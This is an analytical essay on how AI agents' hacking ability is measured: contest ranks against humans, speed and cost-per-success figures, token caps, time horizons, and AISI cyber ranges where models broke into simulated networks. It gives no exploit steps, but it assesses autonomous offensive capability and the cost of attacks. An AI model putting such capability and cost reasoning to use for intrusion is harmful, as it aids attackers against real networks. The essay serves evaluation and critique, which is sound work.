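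Tang and colleagues studied 2,299 chat messages and found that poor prompts and missing context often limited the human teams more than the model did. Under pressure, many teams gave the assistant whole challenges, and less expert users repeated the same requests, hoping for a better answer. An autonomous agent writes its own next prompt using the latest results. Second place is still a generous measure of the agents' ability, because it was the result of the best of 12 combinations and most of the study's participants were undergraduates, 17 of whom had never entered a CTF before.

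### Where "3,600 times faster" comes from

Claims about speed are more extreme than claims about rank. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent CAI as operating 3,600 times faster than humans, but elsewhere limits this to specific tasks and gives an overall figure of 11 times. The data come from the paper *CAI*, which compares the agent's time with the best human time on each of 54 exercises and adds up the times.

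| Difficulty | CAI's total time | Human total time | Human time divided by CAI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 18 minutes | 9 days 21 hours | 799 |
| Easy | 7 hours 21 minutes | 7 hours 11 minutes | 0.98 |
| Medium | 8 hours 17 minutes | 4 days 2 hours | 11.9 |
| Hard | 10 hours 32 minutes | 9 hours 36 minutes | 0.91 |
| Insane | 4 hours 47 minutes | 3 hours 6 minutes | 0.65 |

People were slightly faster than CAI on the easy and hard exercises, and clearly faster on the one rated insane. Nearly three-quarters of the time CAI saved overall came from the very easy exercises, where the human times add up to almost ten days. The rest came from the medium ones.

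Three puzzles account for 96% of those ten days. The best human time for SpookyPass is 4 days and 20 hours, while CAI took 19 seconds. Two forensics puzzles have human times of 2 days and 7 hours each, and CAI solved each in about a minute. For one of them, the ratio of human time to CAI's time is 3,558, which is probably the source of the 3,600 figure.

The human figures are first solve times from Hack The Box. Nobody needs five days of work for a puzzle in the easiest class, so the clock must have kept running while people slept or did other things, or before anyone capable had tried the puzzle. The two forensics times differ by exactly one minute, as they would if somebody had solved both in a row long after the clock started. The human time for a third forensics puzzle in the same class is 10 seconds, about a ninth of CAI's.

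Removing the three slowest puzzles lowers the ratio for very easy exercises from 799 to 39, and removing two more, whose human times run to several hours, lowers it below 3. The overall ratio falls from 11 to 4 without the first three puzzles, and to 1.4 without the robotics exercises as well. The human time for the robotics exercises is a suspiciously round three and a half days. Across the 18 separate Hack The Box puzzles, CAI was 346 times faster by total time, but the median ratio is only 4.5.

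Hack The Box also offers whole machines to break into, and many players race to be first when a new one appears. The recorded human times are therefore much closer to the time people spent working. Across 11 such machines, people took about 16 hours in total, compared with 27 for CAI, and were faster on ten of them. *CAI* concludes that the machines are the more realistic benchmark because players compete much harder on them.

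*CAI* also suggests that several copies of the agent could finish all 11 machines in parallel within 6 hours, compared with 16 hours for the best human teams. But the 16 hours is the sum of 11 separate records. If people also work in parallel, their total is the longest single record, 6 hours and 16 minutes, against 5 hours and 56 minutes for CAI. Parallel work alone can create a large speed ratio. Twenty copies of an agent that needs ten minutes per puzzle finish 20 puzzles in ten minutes, while one equally fast person needs more than three hours. This is a real advantage, because copies of an agent are easier to find than security experts, but it comes from the number of workers rather than their skill.

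The choice of runs favours CAI too. For each exercise, *CAI* uses only the combination of model and agent design that did best, which leaves out slower and failed attempts by the others. A person could also step in during a run.

The cost ratio has the same flaw as the speed ratio. *CAI* multiplies the human times by $48.54 an hour to get $17,218, which is 156 times the $109 the agent spent on its models. SpookyPass alone adds about $5,600 to the human cost, most of it for hours when nobody was working. Without the three slow puzzles and the robotics exercises, the agent is still about 21 times cheaper, so its cost advantage holds up much better than its speed advantage.

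### Counting the tasks that nobody finished

Most speed comparisons leave out failed tasks because they have no solve time. Suppose an agent and a person each attempt six tasks, with an eight-hour limit per task.

| Task | Agent | Person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 2 | 3 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 3 | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 4 | 10 minutes | 1 hour |
| 5 | Unsolved after 8 hours | 3 hours |
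| 6 | Unsolved after 8 hours | 5 hours |

The agent's average solve time is 5 minutes over the four tasks it solved, and the person's is 100 minutes over six. This makes the agent look 20 times faster, partly because the person's two extra successes raise their average. On the four tasks that both solved, the agent took 20 minutes in total and the person took 120, a ratio of 6. That comparison is fair for those four tasks, but it leaves out every task the agent failed to solve.

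The agent's two failures still give a lower bound on its time, since each task would have taken it more than eight hours. Statisticians call such observations censored. Counting each as at least eight hours, the agent needed at least 16 hours and 20 minutes for all six tasks and the person needed 10 hours, so the person was at least 1.6 times faster.

The share of tasks each side has solved as time passes is a better comparison here than a single average time per success. Dividing each side's total working time by its number of successes gives one success every 245 minutes for the agent and one every 100 for the person. With censored data, that calculation assumes each side solves tasks at a constant rate, which fits poorly here because the agent solves a task within ten minutes or not at all.

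| Time allowed per task | Agent | Person |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| 1 hour | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| 3 hours | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 5 hours | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The agent is better for getting quick results and the person is better for getting all six, so no single ratio could express both advantages.

CAI showed this kind of slowdown in another 2025 contest, UWSP Pointer Overflow. Its makers entered it late, and it solved 44 challenges in its first eight and a half hours, or about five an hour. It solved only 14 more in its remaining 15 or so hours of operation, or less than one an hour. Its makers ignored this slowdown when they estimated that it would have reached the maximum score if they had let it run for longer, and the remaining challenges were presumably the hardest.

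The speed figures from NeuroGrid also leave out teams that failed, since Hack The Box takes the median time of only the teams that solved each challenge. It reports that AI teams were 1.4 times faster overall and 4.1 times faster among the top 5%. On the easy challenges, about 20% of AI teams and 6% of human teams succeeded, so the median AI solver was around the top 10% of AI teams and the median human solver around the top 3% of human teams. Comparing a good AI team with an excellent human one makes AI look slower than it is. Part of the increase from 1.4 to 4.1 may come from comparing more equal groups in the top 5%.

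Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* instead reports that, among all teams that solved anything, AI teams were marginally slower on average than human teams. SecurityBrief US adds that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams and often got stuck in unproductive loops. The conflict with Hack The Box's figure of 1.4 could arise because that figure uses medians, which a few very slow teams barely affect, rather than averages.

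### Human teams that bring their own agents

Comparing AI with people also requires people who aren't using AI, and they are becoming harder to identify. Hack The Box asked teams in its 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark to designate accounts for agents. Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* counts 93 such accounts in 54 teams. The 93 accounts were 2.7% of those registered and submitted 4.2% of the flags. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that only 46 of them were active.

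Agents were more common among the highest-ranked teams. Seventeen of the top 25 had one, compared with 16 of the next 75. Agents may have improved those teams' rankings, or skilled teams may have been the first to adopt them. Hack The Box doesn't claim that the agents caused the better results.

Teams also submitted flags earlier each year. Half of all solves came within the first 26.1 hours of the contest in 2024, 16.3 hours in 2025 and 13.8 hours in 2026. The number of teams that completed every challenge rose from two in 2024 to three in 2025 and fifteen in 2026. AI is an obvious possible cause, but the challenges, the entrants and their preparation also changed, and Help Net Security notes that the data cannot separate the causes.

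The 4.2% is probably also too low a measure of AI's contribution. If a person gives a puzzle to a chatbot and submits the answer from an ordinary account, the flag counts as human. An agent that finished 20th in such a contest might have lost to 19 teams that were using the same model.

*The CTF scene is dead* (2026), an essay by a player who has won Australia's largest CTF several times, argues that open scoreboards no longer measure human skill cleanly. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* says the gap between AI and the best human players narrowed during 2025, and cites Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues for cases where AI outperformed people. If human teams in later contests also used AI, a narrow gap could hide a large improvement in the agents, because both sides would have gained from the same models.

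## What does each solved task cost?

Cost per success is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. It accounts for how much an agent's operator spends, which success rates and contest ranks leave out. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting cost per success alongside the success rate in hacking tests, because an attacker often needs only one success and can keep trying. If each attempt costs $1, even an agent that succeeds 1% of the time costs $100 per success on average, which many attackers could pay.

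### From attempts to successes

Suppose attempts cost c on average and succeed with probability p. An operator who makes N attempts spends Nc and can expect Np successes, so each success costs c/p. An operator who stops at the first success can also expect to spend c/p, because the first success takes 1/p attempts on average.

The amount an operator actually pays to solve a task depends on luck. At $1 an attempt and a 1% success rate, half of operators succeed for $69 or less, while about one in 20 still hasn't solved the task after spending $298.

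Irregular gives two examples from its own challenges.

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost of an attempt | Average cost of a successful attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a misused encryption scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

Successful attempts cost less than average because the agent stops when it reaches its goal, while many failed attempts run to the step limit. Quoting only the cost of a successful attempt would make the first challenge look 78 times cheaper than it is, and the second 135 times cheaper. The second challenge costs more partly because Irregular allowed 1,000 steps per attempt instead of 100.

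The same gap appears in searches for unknown flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but all the runs together cost just under $20,000, and nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. The cost per success also depends on what counts as a success. The runs also produced several dozen lesser findings, and if there were 40 findings in all, the average cost was about $500 each.

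If an agent never succeeds, c/p is undefined, but the money spent still gives a lower bound on the cost per success. After n failures, the success probability is unlikely to exceed roughly 3/n, at 95% confidence, so the cost per success is probably at least a third of the total spent. A task that remains unsolved after $10,000 probably costs more than $3,300 per success, while one that the evaluator abandoned after $2 could cost less than a dollar. This is why Irregular wants evaluators to state how much they spent on the tasks that no agent solved.

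Measuring the cost per solved task assumes that a failed attempt costs only money, and Irregular acknowledges that this measure matters less when a failure can alert the defenders.

### Why the cost falls and then rises

When AISI and Irregular tested larger budgets, they also plotted cost per success on difficult tasks. This cost is high at very small budgets because almost no attempts have time to succeed. It falls as the budget grows and more attempts reach the flag. Eventually it rises again, because the extra tokens go mostly to attempts in which the agent has already made a fatal error or met a problem it can't solve. Cost per success is lowest at the budget where the extra spending needed for one more success equals the average cost of the successes so far.

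Individual attempts were fairly cheap. With a cap of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 for an average attempt and less than $60 for the most expensive one. Irregular's average cost over 1,000 steps ranged from under $1 on easier challenges to $20 on most hard ones, and approached $100 on a few. Testing is expensive because it takes many attempts. At $10 each, five attempts at each of 71 tasks cost $3,550 for a single model.

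AISI's hypothetical model can illustrate the shape of the curve. It succeeds 5% of the time with a cap of 2 million tokens and 30% with a cap of 50 million. The example assumes that tokens cost 20 cents per million, every attempt runs to its cap, and each doubling of the cap adds the same number of percentage points.

| Token cap | Success rate | Cost of an attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
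| 1.25 million | 1.3% | $0.25 | $19 |
| 2 million | 5% | $0.40 | $8 |
| 3 million | 8% | $0.60 | $7 |
| 10 million | 17.5% | $2 | $11 |
| 50 million | 30% | $10 | $33 |

The cost per success is lowest with a cap of about 3 million tokens, but more than nine in ten attempts fail at that cap. Raising the cap from 2 million to 50 million tokens multiplies the success rate by six and the cost per success by about four. Real attempts end when the agent finds the flag, so the actual cost is somewhat lower. If successful attempts used 20 million tokens on average, a success at the 50-million-token cap would cost $27 instead of $33.

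*Beyond Success Rate* gives a real example from the Cybench tasks. DeepSeek v4 Flash succeeded in 86.4% of attempts with a cap of $2.10 per attempt, and would have succeeded in 76.1% with a cap of 80 cents. The study reports a cost per solved challenge of $1.45 with the higher cap and $1.03 with the lower one. It appears to divide the cost of three attempts at every challenge by the number solved in an average round, since the totals are too large to cover only one attempt each. By the definition used here, a success therefore cost 48 cents with the higher cap and 34 cents with the lower one. The 12 additional successes under the higher cap cost about $1.54 each.

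Models with similar success rates can also differ in cost. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 76.2% of attempts, almost exactly the rate of DeepSeek v4 Flash under the lower cap, but each success cost three times as much. DeepSeek v4 Flash needed four times as many tool calls but was still cheaper because its tokens cost much less.

### What the average hides

An average cost per success can be misleading when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the hypothetical model attempts 20 tasks. With a cap of 2 million tokens, it always solves one task and never solves the other 19. Attempting every task once costs $8 and produces one success, so its success rate is 5% and its cost per success is $8. With a cap of 50 million tokens, it always solves six of the tasks, so its success rate rises to 30%, and its cost per success rises to $33.

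Both averages differ from the costs of the individual tasks. The easiest task costs 40 cents at the lower cap. The five tasks that need the higher cap cost $10 each, and no number of 40-cent attempts would solve them. The remaining 14 have no known cost at either cap.

If the model instead had a 5% chance of solving each of the 20 tasks at the lower cap, each task would cost $8 to solve on average, and repeated short attempts would be the cheapest way to solve them all. The averages at that cap are the same in both cases, but an attacker or a defender would draw opposite conclusions from the two cases.

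Models solved about 8% of the tasks in AISI's results only when they used more than 10 million tokens. AISI also found that no model could finish the cyber range The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million. A low cost per success at 2 million tokens doesn't show what such tasks would cost.

Refusals can make an average even more misleading. In *Beyond Success Rate*, GPT-5.6 Sol has the lowest cost per success, at about 14 cents, but it succeeded in only 11 of its 117 attempts (9.4%). It refused the other 106, which cost almost nothing. In a later run from an account that OpenAI had verified, it succeeded 87.2% of the time.

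McFadyen and colleagues avoid part of this problem by measuring reliability and token use only on tasks within a model's reach, which they define as those it solves in at least two of five attempts. Evaluators could report costs in the same way, with a cost per success for the tasks within reach and the amount spent without success on the rest.

### A dollar for a weakness worth thousands

*Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, by Irregular and the cloud security company Wiz, describes attacks on ten laboratory websites, each with a weakness modelled on a real one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved the same nine. A success cost less than $1 on six of those sites and between $1 and $10 on the other three. Attempts on those three cost about $2 each and succeeded 30% to 60% of the time, so each success cost about $3.30 to $6.70.

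The agents then had to search the whole domain that hosted the sites and choose their own targets. Each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much as on a single named site, or between $1 and $10. The agents jumped between sites and often dropped promising leads too early. They also missed some of the flags they had found when attacking one site at a time, and the average doesn't show what those flags would cost to find in the wider search.

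For seven of the nine solved challenges, Wiz Research and Irregular list the bounty (the reward for reporting a flaw) for the real-world weakness, which ranges from $2,000 to $27,500. Subtracting the cost of a solve from the bounty doesn't give the profit an agent would make, because every laboratory site had a weakness, while most real sites may not have one that the agent can find. If one site in 100 had such a weakness, and the agent found it half the time at $2 an attempt, each discovery would cost an average of $400. Someone would also have to sort real discoveries from false alarms, which Wiz Research and Irregular say become more common when there is no flag to confirm a success.

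In one real investigation, an agent spent about an hour and 500 tool calls looking for the source of a break-in and found nothing. A human investigator found it in about five minutes with a much broader search. The comparison is a little unfair to the agent because it had started with three web directories from an earlier scan and searched only those, while the human had watched it fail. But a cost per success calculated only from solved challenges would leave out the hour the agent spent.

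### Is ARTEMIS cheaper than a professional?

Jones (2025), in *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*, said that purpose-built agents could outperform most professional penetration testers "at a fraction of the cost". This claim is based on hourly costs. Running ARTEMIS for 16 hours cost Lin and colleagues $291 ($18 an hour) with GPT-5 and $944 ($59 an hour) with the mixed-model version. For people, they used the average salary of an American penetration tester, $125,034 a year, or about $60 an hour.

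The version that cost $18 an hour came seventh. The version that came second cost practically the same per hour as a person.

An hourly rate also doesn't show how many weaknesses are found in an hour. A client who wants weaknesses found cares about the cost per valid finding, which can be estimated from the study's data. The estimates in the table assume that the agents spent money at a steady rate over the 16 hours, since the researchers scored only the first ten, and that each professional worked for ten hours.

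| Entrant | Cost of ten hours | Valid findings | Cost per valid finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | $182 | 6 | $30 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | $590 | 9 | $66 |
| Ten professionals, at $60 an hour | $6,000 | 69 | $87 |
| Ten professionals, at the $2,000 each received | $20,000 | 69 | $290 |

Per valid finding, both versions of ARTEMIS were cheaper than the average professional. Switching from hourly cost to this measure helps the mixed-model version most, because it found more than the average professional for almost the same hourly cost. However, the two most productive professionals were cheaper than the mixed-model version, with 13 valid findings each, or one for every $46 of salary.

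Valid findings also differ in value. Per critical weakness, the GPT-5 version cost $91, the mixed-model version $118 and the professionals about $220 at the salary rate. The order stays the same, but the GPT-5 figure is based on two findings and the mixed-model figure on five.

### The rest of the bill

The human cost depends most on the hourly rate. The $60 rate is salary alone, without the employer's taxes, holidays, equipment or hours between clients. The testers' flat fee was equivalent to as much as $200 an hour. A company with its own security staff might reasonably use a figure near $60, and one that hires outsiders a figure near $200. The same agent can therefore look slightly cheaper than a person or several times cheaper.

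Human failures cost money too. In the earlier example of four professionals, METR's method gives a task length of 3 hours, which would cost $180 at $60 an hour. But the employer would pay for all 22.5 hours, including 16 spent by the two people who failed, so each of the two successes would cost $675. Using clock time instead can overstate the human cost. CAI's 156-fold cost advantage, for example, includes pay for hours when people were probably asleep.

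False reports add to the agents' costs because someone has to check them. Suppose a professional on $60 an hour needs one hour to check each report from the university network. The GPT-5 version submitted 11 reports to get 6 valid findings, so checking raises its cost per valid finding from $30 to $140. The mixed-model version's cost rises from $66 to $139. The professionals had 69 valid findings in 71 reports, and their cost rises from $87 to $149. Both agent versions are then only about $10 cheaper per valid finding than professionals at the salary rate, but they keep a larger advantage over professionals at the $2,000 fee.

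Some findings are much cheaper to check. Carlini and colleagues looked mainly for memory errors, which a standard tool can confirm automatically. Anthropic still pays outside professionals to validate every report before it goes to the software's maintainers.

Supervision costs even more on a live network. A researcher watched ARTEMIS for ten hours. Paying someone $60 an hour to do the same would raise the cost per valid finding to about $130 for either version, excluding the cost of checking reports, and the professionals would then be cheaper. An operator who didn't care about damage could skip supervision, so this expense falls more on legitimate testers than on criminals.

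Building the scaffold also costs money. The team behind the best agent in Palisade's Cyber Apocalypse contest spent about 500 hours building it, which would cost $30,000 at $60 an hour. That adds $300 to the cost of each success if spread over 100 successes, or $3 if spread over 10,000. ARTEMIS is free to download, so later users can avoid most of this cost, although they may still have to adapt it to their targets.

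The price of an agent's work can change much faster than a professional's wages. Irregular suggests that a challenge costing $500 today might cost $50 in a year, and recommends reporting token counts as well as dollars so that readers can update the figure. If all token prices fell tenfold, so would every cost in the hypothetical model's table, but the cheapest cap would still be about 3 million tokens.

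New models don't always lower the cost per success. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GPT-5.5 solved more of its long attack scenarios than GPT-5.4, at a lower cost per success. Irregular reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost per success was similar to GPT-5.5's or slightly higher.

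## What can be compared once agents solve almost every task?

Success rates and time horizons depend on agents sometimes failing. By May 2026, the strongest agents almost never failed AISI's self-contained hacking tasks, so neither measure could show the limit of their ability. Cyber ranges, which require long chains of steps, remained difficult for longer, but by December two models were solving AISI's hardest range in every completed run.

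### Too few failures

Suppose one agent solves 98% of its tasks and a newer one solves 99%. The newer agent fails half as often, and on METR's curve, with its average slope of 0.6, its time horizon is more than twice as long. But an evaluator would need about 2,300 attempts from each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The same increase in time horizon would take a weaker agent from 50% to 67%, and about 130 attempts per agent would give the same chance of detecting it. McFadyen and colleagues made 355 attempts with each model on their hacking tasks.

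Harder tests can still separate the leading models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra had much higher success rates than the older GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, the set that uses real software and hardware: 63% against 14% on easy challenges, 30% against 15% on medium ones and 39% against 17% on hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide. Neither model solved a challenge in the top tier, which leaves room for later models to improve.

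A time horizon can't be estimated unless the agent fails some longer tasks, because those failures are needed to locate where the fitted curve drops to 50% or 80%. If the agent succeeds in every attempt, a longer horizon always fits slightly better, so the best-fitting horizon is infinite.

Agents came close to solving almost every AISI task in May, when Claude Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt and GPT-5.5 nearly did. AISI adds that its tasks, which take up to 12 hours, are too short to show how sharply the two models' reliability would fall on longer ones.

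The table below shows how little an evaluator can learn from six successes. All six are treated as ten-hour tasks, with the same slope of 0.6 and the assumption that an agent solves a given task either every time or never.

| Share of ten-hour tasks the agent can solve | Chance of solving all six | 80% horizon | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 3 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 26% | 10 hours | 50 hours |
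| 90% | 53% | 26 hours | 127 hours |
| 98% | 89% | 180 hours | 900 hours |

An agent from any of these rows could have solved all six tasks, though the first would have needed some luck. The 80% horizon in the last row is more than 50 times that in the first. The first agent would also fail about one in five three-hour tasks, so results on shorter tasks help to rule out the low figures. To rule out the high figures, the evaluator needs longer tasks, including some that the agent fails.

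Longer tasks are expensive to time. Paying five professionals $200 an hour to attempt one 40-hour task would cost $40,000, and some of them might not finish. A handful of such tasks would still leave the time horizon uncertain. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the choice of tasks is the most important source of uncertainty in a horizon, ahead of the choice of curve.

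### A limit that creates failures

AISI's token cap keeps the time horizon measurable. An agent that would eventually solve a ten-hour task runs out of tokens, and AISI counts the attempt as a failure, so the success curve again crosses the threshold that defines the horizon. Because AISI applies the same cap to old and new models, a longer horizon can't result from a larger token budget.

The objection is that the resulting figure is far too low. In later work on token budgets, AISI estimated that raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the leading models' 80% horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For one recent model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

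Even the 14-hour estimate is uncertain, because it is longer than AISI's longest task and so depends on extending the curve beyond the data. AISI also used a penalised fit, which discourages extreme curves and can give a finite estimate even when failures are very rare. With so few failures on long tasks, the strength of the penalty may affect the estimate.

The token cap affects how fast measured time horizons grow, as well as how long they are. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that horizons grew about 60% faster, on a logarithmic scale, with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. That would shorten AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months to just under three. This weakens the main argument for the cap, that it makes models comparable over time. Every model gets the same number of tokens, but newer models make better use of extra tokens, so a low cap hides part of their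 improvement.

As token prices fall, an attacker with $100 can buy more tokens each year, while AISI's token cap stays the same. A cap in dollars would keep up with what attackers can afford, but the results would then reflect changes in price as well as changes in ability.

The present cap also won't keep the test useful for long, because Mythos Preview already solves the longest tasks within it. AISI could lower the cap again, but at a very low cap the test mostly measures how efficiently an agent uses its budget. The capped horizon is still worth publishing to rank models, provided a result at a much larger budget appears beside it, but it is a poor measure of how long a task an agent can complete.

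Evaluators can also report the smallest budget at which an agent reaches a chosen success rate. Suppose two agents both solve every task with 50 million tokens, but one needs 3 million to reach 80% success and the other needs 12 million. They have the same success rate at the full budget but differ fourfold in the budget needed for 80%, which can keep falling after the success rate at the full budget has reached 100%.

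### Counting steps through a network

On a cyber range, an evaluator can measure how far an agent gets even if it never finishes. AISI's first two ranges were The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, and Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. None of them finished The Last Ones, so all seven had a success rate of zero, but the number of steps they completed differed widely.

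The first two rows of the table come from that paper, the next two from AISI's April post on Mythos Preview, and the last two from its May post.

| Model | Token budget | Average steps, out of 32 | Full solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
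| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 100 million | Not stated | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | Not stated | 3 of 10 |

Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps the agents completed by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The operator needed no particular technical skill for this gain. Part of the rise from 1.7 to 22 steps in the table therefore comes from the larger budget, and only the first two rows compare different models at the same small budget.

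Full solves are a cruder measure than average steps completed because they ignore progress in unfinished runs. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished twice as often as GPT-5.5, but with ten attempts each, two equally good agents would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. Average steps, however, don't show how uneven the runs were. In April, three of Mythos Preview's ten runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18.

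Because the steps come in sequence, an agent that gets stuck on one is never tested on later ones. On Cooling Tower, the most recent models in the paper averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and none got beyond three. Mythos Preview also failed to finish in April, but AISI explains that it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. By May, the newer version had finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

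### Why steps do not convert into hours

The best single run in AISI's paper completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 6 hours for those steps and 14 hours for the whole attack, so the agent had done 43% of the work measured by human time. The expert would average about 16 minutes on each completed step and about 48 minutes on each of the remaining ten.

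The range's designers decide what counts as a step, and steps can differ in length. One might be a quick search for information and another several hours of analysis. If AISI had divided one of the unfinished steps into four, the same run would have completed 22 of 35 steps, or 63%.

An average number of steps is even harder to convert into human working time. Suppose, for simplicity, that the first 22 steps take the expert 16 minutes each. An agent that stops after step 22 in every run then completes about 6 hours of human work per run. Mythos Preview also averaged 22 steps, but three of its runs covered the full 14 hours and the other seven covered about 5 hours each, for an average of about 7.5 hours per run.

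AISI's estimate for the whole range has also changed, from 14 hours in the paper to 20 in the April post. AISI didn't explain the increase in that post. It may have altered the range or consulted different experts, or the same experts may have reconsidered. A factor of 1.4 is small compared with the usual error in such estimates, but anyone who converts a full solve into human time would record half a doubling even if the agent hadn't changed.

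The new total doesn't show which steps account for the extra six hours. The best run in the paper covered 30% of the human work if those hours all belong to the ten steps it left unfinished, and 60% if they all belong to the steps it completed. AISI avoids these problems by leaving the ranges out of its time horizons, because it considered two ranges too few.

### A harder range, solved at the first attempt

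AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI planted a weak route for agents to find in an earlier range, The Last Ones, but not in this one. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether models could find and exploit their own route through a network whose design had passed a security review. The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review it.

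AISI tested three OpenAI models. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the median times and costs from the technical report.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

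The success rate clearly separates GPT-5.6 Sol from its successors, but not the two Astra models from each other. Even the perfect scores leave some doubt about reliability on this range, since an agent with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs. All 12 runs were also on the same network, so they are much weaker evidence about other networks than successes on 12 different ranges would be.

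GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are also hard to interpret. Zero Energy has no planted route, so it lacks the ready-made list of steps that allows partial credit on The Last Ones, and the result doesn't show how close the model came to solving it. AISI acknowledges that the model, which failed under the test's conditions, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

Those conditions favoured the models. AISI tested the models without the safeguards that limit how much their public versions help with hacking. The network's computers had automated protection, but no people or AI systems watched for intruders and responded to them. One of the usual Windows protections was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.

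A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. They began with a computer connected to the network and no login details, but they could reach internal systems that were meant to be out of range. Thesis9 reports that AISI regards this as equivalent to starting with a foothold inside the network. Zero Energy therefore mostly tested what an intruder can do after getting in. AISI plans to test outside and inside starting points separately in the next version.

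Other conditions made the task harder, or at least different. The models had no internet access, and no human helped them. AISI told them to gain administrative control of the research part of the network and left them to work out how. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services, real users or old systems. A small network gives an attacker less to explore but also fewer mistakes to exploit. AISI reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen agents do on its earlier ranges.

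### What the hours and dollars add

When every run succeeds, the median time is also the time limit at which half the runs would have succeeded. With a limit of 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate would have been about 50%, and GPT-6 Astra's would have been lower. The two models look equal only because AISI gave both enough time to finish. (GPT-5.6 Sol has no median time, but if it had kept going, its median would have been longer than whatever limit stopped it.)

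Elapsed time depends partly on how quickly a company runs its model, but here the cost supports the same conclusion. GPT-6.2 Astra was 2.8 times faster than GPT-6 Astra and 2.6 times cheaper. If OpenAI had only run the newer model faster, the time would have fallen but not the cost. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore probably needed less work to break in, unless the price per token also differed. Zorz reports that its median run used 73.1 million tokens, about 30 times AISI's cap for calculating time horizons.

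Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Like the first solve time in a human contest, this is the best of several attempts, not a typical result. It still matters to an operator in a hurry, who could start 12 copies at once and stop them all when the first one finished. Each copy would have cost roughly $50 by then, so the operator would pay about $600 for a success in about five hours, compared with $168 for one that typically takes 15 hours.

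None of these figures compares the models with people. Zorz's account of the technical report mentions no human completion time for Zero Energy. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, but Thesis9 rightly objects to using those five months as the human time, because building a network and breaking into it are different jobs.

Costs can still be compared in a limited way. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy was $168, which would pay for 2.8 hours of a professional's time at $60 an hour, or 50 minutes at $200 an hour. To match that cost, a professional would have to break into the network within that time. That seems very unlikely, given that AISI estimates 20 hours for The Last Ones, a much weaker network with a planted route. The agent is therefore almost certainly cheaper per success if only model costs are counted, though its operator may also have to pay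 for the scaffold and supervision.

Speed is harder to judge because the comparison depends on how long a skilled person would need. If the person needed 40 hours of work, GPT-6.2 Astra would be 2.6 times faster by the median, while GPT-6 Astra would be slightly slower than the person. If the person needed 400 hours, both models would be much faster. The person would also have to sleep and an agent would not, so the gap in elapsed time would be wider than the gap in working time.

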